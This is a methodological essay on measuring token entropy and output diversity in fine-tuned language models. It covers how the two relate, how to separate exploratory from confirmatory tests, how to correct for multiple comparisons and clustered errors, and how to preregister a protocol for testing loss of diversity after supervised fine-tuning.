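Suppose one context always leads to "cat" and another always leads to "dog". Each context's distribution has a concentration of 1 and no entropy. The average of the two distributions gives each word a probability of 0.5, so its concentration is only 0.5. The variation between contexts accounts for the difference of 0.5.

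Srivastava measured the effect in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 200 book passages at a temperature of 0.1. C_within was 0.90 and the variation between contexts was 0.88, so C_pooled was 0.02. The collision entropy of the average distribution was 5.65 bits, compared with 0.14 bits implied by C_within. Variation between contexts also helps explain how hyperfitted models can write less repetitive text despite very low token entropy.

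The identity gives a different ranking of the two story-writing models from token entropy:

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| C_within | 0.991 | 0.5 |
| Variation between contexts | 0.990 | 0.495 |
| C_pooled | 0.00125 | 0.005 |
| Collision entropy of the average distribution | 9.6 bits | 7.6 bits |

Model A uses 800 different words across its eight stories, and Model B uses 200. But variation between contexts includes changes within a single story, so a model that always wrote the same story of 100 different words would have a pooled collision entropy of 6.6 bits and no diversity between outputs.

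An analyst can separate the two by applying the identity to the word frequencies of whole outputs instead of to next-token distributions. Every output from either model uses 100 different words, so its concentration is 0.01. Subtracting C_pooled from this gives a variation between outputs of 0.00875 for Model A and 0.005 for Model B. This measures only vocabulary, so it would miss the difference between two plots told with the same words.

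### How well entropy predicts diversity

Cheng and colleagues tested how entropy relates to diversity across their three model families and four tasks. For each model and prompt, they computed the average embedding distance between 100 outputs and the average entropy rate of the same outputs. Their regression used 2,400 observations and adjusted for task, prompt, model family and output length.

Because the distances lay between 0 and 1, the regression predicted their log-odds, ln[D / (1 − D)]. Without the terms for other variables, the fitted relationships were:

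base models: 0.688R

tuned models: −0.325 + 2.011R

R is the entropy rate in standard deviations above or below the average. Diversity rose with entropy for both base and tuned models, but nearly three times as steeply for tuned models. For sentence completion at the regression's reference length, raising R from 0 to 1 increases the predicted distance from 0.29 to 0.45 for base models and from 0.23 to 0.69 for tuned models.

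The −0.325 means that tuned models were less diverse than base models when both had average entropy and the reference length. Ignoring differences in how length affects the two groups, this gap disappears at about 0.25 standard deviations above average entropy and reverses beyond that. Most tuned results were below that point. The published branching factors imply an overall average of about 1.0 nats per token, and among the 12 tuned combinations of model and task, only Llama's stories exceeded that average.

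Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuned models turn uncertainty into differences of meaning more efficiently. But diversity may rise quickly at low entropy and level off at high entropy in every model. Tuned models would then have a steeper slope because most of their entropy rates are low. Comparing the slopes only over entropy rates that both groups share would help distinguish these explanations.

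The difference in slopes also depends on how the researchers measured diversity. They repeated the analysis with another embedding model, with a different instruction to the original embedding model, and with two other measures. These were the Vendi score, which is an effective number of distinct outputs computed from their similarities, and semantic entropy based on a judge.

| Measure of diversity | Base slope | Tuned slope | Ratio |
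|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT embeddings | 0.688 | 2.011 | 2.9 |
| ModernBERT, clustering instruction | 0.515 | 1.621 | 3.1 |
| E5-Mistral embeddings | 0.295 | 1.356 | 4.6 |
| Vendi score | 0.576 | 1.615 | 2.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.659 | 1.104 | 1.7 |

The slope was steeper for tuned models in every analysis, so the direction of the result is fairly convincing, but its size is less certain. The semantic-entropy analysis used a different regression, so its slopes can't be compared directly with the others. Calculating entropy from the 5,000 most likely tokens instead of 100 left the slopes similar, at 0.562 and 2.059, but weakened the evidence that tuned models are less diverse at average entropy (estimate −0.181, p = 0.074).

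The regression describes differences between prompts and models, so it does not show how diversity would change if someone raised a model's entropy. Open-ended prompts can increase both entropy and diversity, while a higher temperature might raise entropy by adding only synonyms or errors. So an analyst can't use the regression's slopes to convert a measured change in entropy into a change in diversity.

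### Interpreting the two changes together

The analyst should measure entropy and diversity on the same prompts and, where possible, the same outputs. Repeating the test with a prompt that asks for varied answers also helps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this reliably increased embedding diversity, so a model that gives similar answers by default may still be able to give different ones. The evidence of a loss is stronger if a tuned model remains less varied than its base model even when asked for variety, as in most of Springer and colleagues' tests.

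| Entropy per token | Diversity of outputs | Possible explanation | What to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The model favours fewer ideas, or makes fewer kinds of mistakes | Diversity among correct or acceptable outputs, and which of the base model's answers have disappeared |
| Falls | Rises | Wording has become predictable, but a few early choices lead to different content | Entropy by position, groups of outputs by meaning, and whether the base model was repeating itself |
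| Rises | Falls | The model has more ways to phrase fewer ideas | Semantic entropy, final answers, and diversity of wording separately from meaning |
| Rises | Rises | The model has more useful alternatives, or produces more errors and irrelevant text | Accuracy or human ratings, the outputs themselves, and log loss on human text |

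## Turning an exploratory entropy finding into a confirmatory test

An analyst who compares two models in enough ways will almost always find some difference in entropy. If the analyst chose the measure, prompts or positions after noticing the difference, an ordinary significance test can't show whether the difference would appear again. The finding is then a hypothesis, and testing it requires fixing a plan and then collecting new data.

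### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

In exploratory analysis, the analyst settles the question, or some of the choices about how to answer it, after seeing the data. In confirmatory analysis, the analyst sets the hypothesis, measure and decision rule before seeing the data. *Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry* explains that regulated medical research labels exploratory studies Phase 1 or Phase 2 and confirmatory studies Phase 3. Without such labels, readers depend on researchers to tell them which kind of analysis they are reading.

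*Preregistration of exploratory research* calls it a logical fallacy to discover a phenomenon and confirm it with the same data. The problem is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. It is correct only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Suppose an analyst measures an entropy difference on stories and on news articles, then tests only the larger difference. If fine-tuning had no effect and the two measurements are independent and equally precise, a test at the 5% level will be significant 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²).

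Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe four ways to arrive at a test. In their notation, T is the test, y is the data and φ is the set of choices, such as which cases to exclude.

| Test | How the analyst chooses it | Example with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| T(y) | Only one test is possible | An interface returns one number per model |
| T(y; φ) | From several possible tests, before seeing the data | A written plan specifies average token entropy on 200 story requests |
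| T(y; φ(y)) | After seeing the data, but runs only one | The models seem to differ most late in their outputs, so the analyst tests late positions |
| T(y; φ_best(y)) | Runs many and reports the best | The analyst tests every range of positions and reports the smallest p-value |

Gelman and Loken argue that many researchers let the data guide their choice of test without noticing. These researchers know they did not run many tests, so they often believe they chose theirs in advance. The data can guide the choice because one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2011 paper by Daryl Bem, which claimed that students could sense the future position of erotic pictures but not of other pictures. Bem and two colleagues replied to critics that earlier studies had led them to this exact prediction. Gelman and Loken accept that account,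 but point out that unusually bad guesses about erotic pictures would also have fitted the theory, because arousal could have interfered with the students' ability.

The claim that fine-tuning has narrowed a model is just as flexible. It fits a fall in token entropy, but also a rise in token entropy with a fall in answer entropy, as happened with ProRL. If entropy falls only on open-ended prompts, an analyst could say that those prompts had more variety to lose. If it falls only in the first few tokens, stock openings could be the reason. An analyst can therefore find a reasonable explanation for almost any result.

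Stating a hypothesis in advance is therefore not enough to make a test confirmatory. According to *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory*, people often equate having a prior hypothesis with having planned the analysis, although an analyst can have the first without the second. For example, if an analyst predicts that DPO will lower entropy but chooses the prompts after seeing the results, the test is still exploratory.

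Exploratory work is no less valuable than confirmatory work. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* argues that starting with exploration can be more efficient when theory is unclear or the data are complex, and both conditions are common in work on fine-tuning. Exploration can also reveal effects that nobody would have planned to test for, such as text-davinci-002 favouring the number 97.

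### Seventy-two ways to compare two models

The choices described in earlier sections multiply quickly. Suppose an analyst considers:

- two measures (token entropy and varentropy)
- three summaries (a total for each output, an average for each output and an average over all tokens)
- two decoding settings (all tokens and the top 90% of probability)
- three prompt sets (mathematics, stories and general questions)
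- two position windows (the first 50 tokens and the whole output)

This makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 analyses. If they were independent and fine-tuning had no effect, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95^72 = 0.975

Real analyses of the same two models are correlated because many of them use the same outputs. The table shows what happens if every pair of analyses has the same correlation and the test statistics are normally distributed.

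| Correlation | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 21% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 5% | 3.6 |

Correlation between analyses lowers the chance of getting any false positives but leaves their average number at 3.6, so they tend to occur together. At a correlation of 0.9, a comparison with at least one false positive has about 17 on average. An analyst who sees 17 analyses agree might conclude that the result is robust, even though most of the agreement comes from the same chance variation.

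The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of analyses, which limits the chance of any false positive to 5% however correlated the analyses are. Here the threshold would be about 0.0007, which is stricter than necessary for highly correlated analyses. The correction also requires counting every analysis, including those the analyst would have run if the data had looked different. It is easier to choose one primary analysis in advance and test it at 5%.

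Waldron and Allen (2022) warn in *Not all pre-registrations are equal* that selection also exaggerates the size of an effect. With 72 independent analyses and no real effect, the largest difference in a given direction averages about 2.4 standard errors. An analyst should expect a smaller difference in the confirmatory test than in the exploratory analysis, and collect enough data to detect it.

Gelman and Loken note that multiple comparisons would not be a huge problem if real differences were large and measurement were precise. A fall in branching factor from 12 to 1.2 does not become doubtful just because the analyst could have averaged it differently, but a difference of 0.1 nats is doubtful if it appears with one summary statistic and vanishes with another.

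### Five million tokens from one training run

Language models can generate as much text as an analyst wants, which makes it easy to overestimate the amount of evidence. Tokens in the same output share a topic and a style, so their entropies tend to be similar. If every pair of tokens in an output of n tokens has a correlation of ρ, the output is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. For 500 tokens and a correlation of 0.05, this is 500 / 25.95, or about 19. Ten thousand such outputs contain five million tokens but only about 193,000 independent observations. A standard error that ignores the correlation is too small by a factor of √25.95, or 5.1.

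Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for this kind of problem. They add a term for members of the same cluster:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_{i≠j} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here s_ic is the score of item i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall mean and n is the total number of items. If items in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to tests whose questions come in groups. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which has several questions about each passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points on MGSM, which has each question translated into several languages.

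Miller also warns against treating several answers to one question as independent, so for entropy the cluster should usually be the prompt.

Clustering by prompt still doesn't account for variation between training runs. Fine-tuning the same model again with another random seed gives a somewhat different model, and we can't learn how different from the first model's text, however much we generate. Suppose a fine-tuned model and its matched control each generate five million tokens, token entropy has a standard deviation of 1 nat, and the two models' average entropies differ by 0.10 nats. Suppose also that a model's average entropy varies between repeated training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats.

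| Sources of variation included | Standard error of the difference (nats) | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, treated as independent | 0.0006 | 158 |
| Tokens, with a correlation of 0.05 within outputs | 0.003 | 31 |
| Tokens and training runs | 0.071 | 1.4 |

The difference between these two models is real, but it's unclear whether the training method caused it, because two runs of the same method could easily differ by this much. Treating the five million tokens as repeated tests of the method is false replication, since they all measure the same training run. With only one run per method, the analyst can't estimate the variation between runs, given here as 0.05 nats.

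The kind of new data an analyst needs depends on the claim:

| New data | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| More outputs to the same prompts | Did chance in sampling produce the difference? |
| New prompts | Do these two models also differ on other requests of this kind? |
| New training runs | Does the training method cause the difference? |
| New base models and datasets | Does the method have the same effect elsewhere? |

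A company needs only new prompts to test whether its new chatbot is more predictable than the old one, because the question is about those two models. A researcher who claims that DPO lowers entropy also needs new training runs.

### Entropy plots as an auxiliary analysis

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports an entropy comparison with restraint. To reduce forgetting, the paper proposes penalizing changes to the most influential directions in a model's weight matrices. The researchers compared the starting model with four fine-tuned versions, one trained with the new method. For each prompt, they averaged token entropy over a greedy output of up to 128 tokens, then plotted the distribution of these averages. They did this for three models on 12 benchmarks.

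For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the new method often gave a broader range of entropies than ordinary SFT or DFT. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its entropies often stayed above DFT's, but not always by a large margin. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its entropies were generally similar to those of the stronger alternatives. Because the results differed by model, the paper presents the plots as auxiliary analysis, not a primary claim.

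It is right to treat the entropy plots as exploratory. With five distributions in each of 36 plots, there are 360 pairs to compare, and some will look striking by chance. Showing only the smallest model would have suggested that the new method reliably preserves entropy. Based on these plots, a later test could check whether the method leaves higher token entropy than ordinary SFT. That test should use longer outputs, because 128 tokens cover only the opening of a typical reasoning solution.

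### Branching factor and majority votes

A prediction can hold for the comparison it describes but fail when researchers extend it. Yang and colleagues predicted that models with a low branching factor would vary less in majority voting, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common one. In particular, they expected reasoning models to vary less than ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size. They tested six models on science and mathematics questions and estimated the standard deviation of accuracy by repeatedly resampling each model's answers.

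| Model | Branching factor | Standard deviation, one vote | Standard deviation, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.23 | 14.34 | 3.21 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 16.37 | 5.12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.31 | 27.78 | 9.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 | 27.10 | 9.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 31.54 | 12.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 36.41 | 14.05 |

Within each size, the models with lower branching factors varied less. A random order would match this prediction at both sizes in only 1 of 36 cases. The relationship does not hold across sizes. The two reasoning models have the same branching factor, but the smaller one varied almost twice as much with one vote. It also varied far more than Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has a higher branching factor. Yang and colleagues call branching factor a strong predictor of the standard deviation, but these results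 support that claim only for models of the same size.

Accuracy may explain part of the pattern, since a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary. Among the three smaller models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. But accuracy can't explain the whole pattern, because Llama-3-70B and its instruction-tuned version were almost equally accurate at the same sampling settings but had very different standard deviations.

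Yang and colleagues also report that their branching factors varied by only about 0.01 when they resampled the outputs. They therefore measured each model precisely, but a claim about what predicts variation between models still depends on a sample of six. A confirmatory test would need several new models at each of several sizes, and a hypothesis about whether branching factor adds predictive power beyond size and accuracy.

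### An unexpected result about reasoning

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, started from a theory that people communicate best when they spread information evenly, and asked whether information is also spread evenly in reasoning models' correct solutions. They split each solution into paragraphs, averaged the token entropy in each and rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1. They then computed the variance of these averages and counted unusually large jumps between neighbouring paragraphs.

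To test these measures, they had three models write five solutions to each problem, used each measure to select one, and compared accuracy. They concluded that the better solutions had few sudden jumps but high variance overall, although they had expected evenness to accompany correct answers.

Results that contradict researchers' expectations are less likely to come from wishful analysis, but the choice of measure can still affect them. Gwak and colleagues preferred entropy to two alternatives based on log-probability partly because it best separated accurate from inaccurate solutions on AIME 2025, which was also part of the main test. Selecting the solution with the highest variance was more accurate than selecting the one with the lowest for all three models on AIME 2025, but in only four of nine comparisons on the other three mathematics benchmarks.

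The result was stronger outside mathematics, where high variance did better in all six comparisons on science and law-school admission questions. The finding about sudden jumps was also more consistent. In mathematics, selecting the solution with the fewest jumps beat selecting the one with the most in 10 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other two.

Gwak and colleagues repeated their main experiment with three random seeds. The seeds changed which solutions the released models wrote, but not the models' training. Three such repeats are enough to support a claim about choosing among solutions, but would not be enough for one about the effect of training.

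Gwak and colleagues use entropy to represent how much information each step carries, not as a direct measure of progress, factual correctness or sound logic. High entropy can reflect useful exploration or confusion, and low entropy can reflect justified confidence or early commitment to a mistake. This fits their results, in which selecting the lowest-entropy solution raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 40% to 48% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but lowered it from 67% to 60% for Qwen3-8B. A confirmatory test of quality or variety therefore needs an outcome that does not come from the model's own probabilities.

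### A sample protocol

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Olmo 3 Think's loss of diversity to the use of only two source models for its SFT examples, but they could not isolate that effect. Their explanation is therefore a good candidate for a confirmatory test. The following plan, with illustrative numbers, tests it on stories.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | SFT on stories from one source model leaves lower token entropy than SFT on stories from eight source models |
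| Training runs | Eight pairs, each with a different single source model. The matched control in each pair uses all eight sources equally. Both runs share the base model, story requests, number of training tokens, settings and random seed |
| Test prompts | 150 new story requests for each pair, with 16 outputs per request from each model |
| Primary measure | Token entropy over the first 200 tokens, from all logits at temperature 1, averaged within outputs, then over outputs and requests |
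| Diversity measure | Share of output pairs for the same request that have different plots, according to a judge model that does not know which model wrote them |
| Smallest effect of interest | 0.10 nats per token for entropy and 5 percentage points for diversity |
| Exclusions | Drop a pair only if either training run fails to finish. Keep every output, and report how many end before 200 tokens |

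The analyst should publish a dated plan before generating the test outputs. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that people can unintentionally present an exploratory result as a prediction because it seems obvious in hindsight, and a dated plan guards against this. The plan also has to be specific. Waldron and Allen warn that some formats for registering studies still allow flexible analyses to be labeled confirmatory. A plan that said only "compare entropy" would leave all 72 analyses open. The analyst can test whether the plan is specific enough by giving it to two colleagues and seeing whether they would run the same analysis.

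*Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* supports registering plans for data that already exist, but old outputs can't serve as the test data if the hypothesis came from them. Generating new outputs doesn't take much compute, so there is little reason to reuse the old ones.

Miller's formula gives the number of prompts needed to compare one pair of models:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

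Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two models, σ² is the variance among one model's outputs to the same prompt, and K is the number of outputs per prompt. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. Suppose the exploratory estimates are 0.4 nats for ω and 0.3 nats for σ in both models. Detecting a difference of 0.10 nats then takes 267 prompts with one output each, 135 with 16 outputs each, or 126 with unlimited outputs.

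The formula does not cover variation between training runs, which is why the plan has eight pairs. The analyst computes one entropy difference per pair, the control minus the single-source model, and treats the eight differences as the data. Giving each pair its own prompts means that these differences also reflect variation between prompts. The 95% confidence interval is

mean ± 2.36 · s / √8

where s is the standard deviation of the eight differences. If s is 0.08 nats, the interval extends 0.067 nats either side of the mean. The decision rule compares the interval with the smallest effect of interest, 0.10 nats, which corresponds to a branching factor about 10% lower:

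- If the whole interval is above 0.10, the result supports the hypothesis. This requires an average difference of more than 0.167 nats.
- If the whole interval is below 0.10, the result counts against the hypothesis. This requires an average difference of less than 0.033 nats.
- Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

The inconclusive range is wide because there are only eight pairs. Sixteen pairs would reduce the margin from 0.067 to 0.043 nats, but each pair would need a different source model, because two runs trained on text from the same source would form a cluster.

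The analyst tests diversity in the same way, but only if the entropy result supports the hypothesis. Fixing this order in advance keeps the second test from raising the chance of a false claim. If entropy is lower but the plots are as varied as the control's, the single-source models are more predictable, but the claim that they have lost variety fails.

The plan should also list results that would point to another cause. If one pair shows a large difference and the other seven show almost none, something about that pair's source model explains the difference better than the number of sources does. If the single-source models often fail to write a story when asked, that failure may explain their entropy.

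### Reporting a finding that remains exploratory

Many entropy findings will never get a confirmatory test, because training 16 models is expensive. They are still worth publishing if readers can see how the analyst found them. With invented figures, a report could read:

> The fine-tuned model had lower token entropy than the other model on story requests (0.8 nats per token, compared with 1.1). We chose this comparison after looking at 72, of which 31 showed a clear fall, 29 little change and 12 a clear rise. Each model comes from one training run, so the difference may be specific to these runs. We did not measure whether the stories were less varied. We give no p-value, and suggest testing the difference on new requests and new training runs.

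The wording "the fine-tuned model had lower entropy" describes two particular models. "Fine-tuning lowers entropy" would be a causal claim, which one run per model can't establish. Reporting the results of all 72 comparisons lets readers judge whether the chosen one is typical.

Several exploratory reports cannot replace a confirmatory test, even if they agree. *Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry* makes this point about meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. If each research team published the summary that showed the largest fall in entropy, the average of their results would be precise but would exaggerate the effect.
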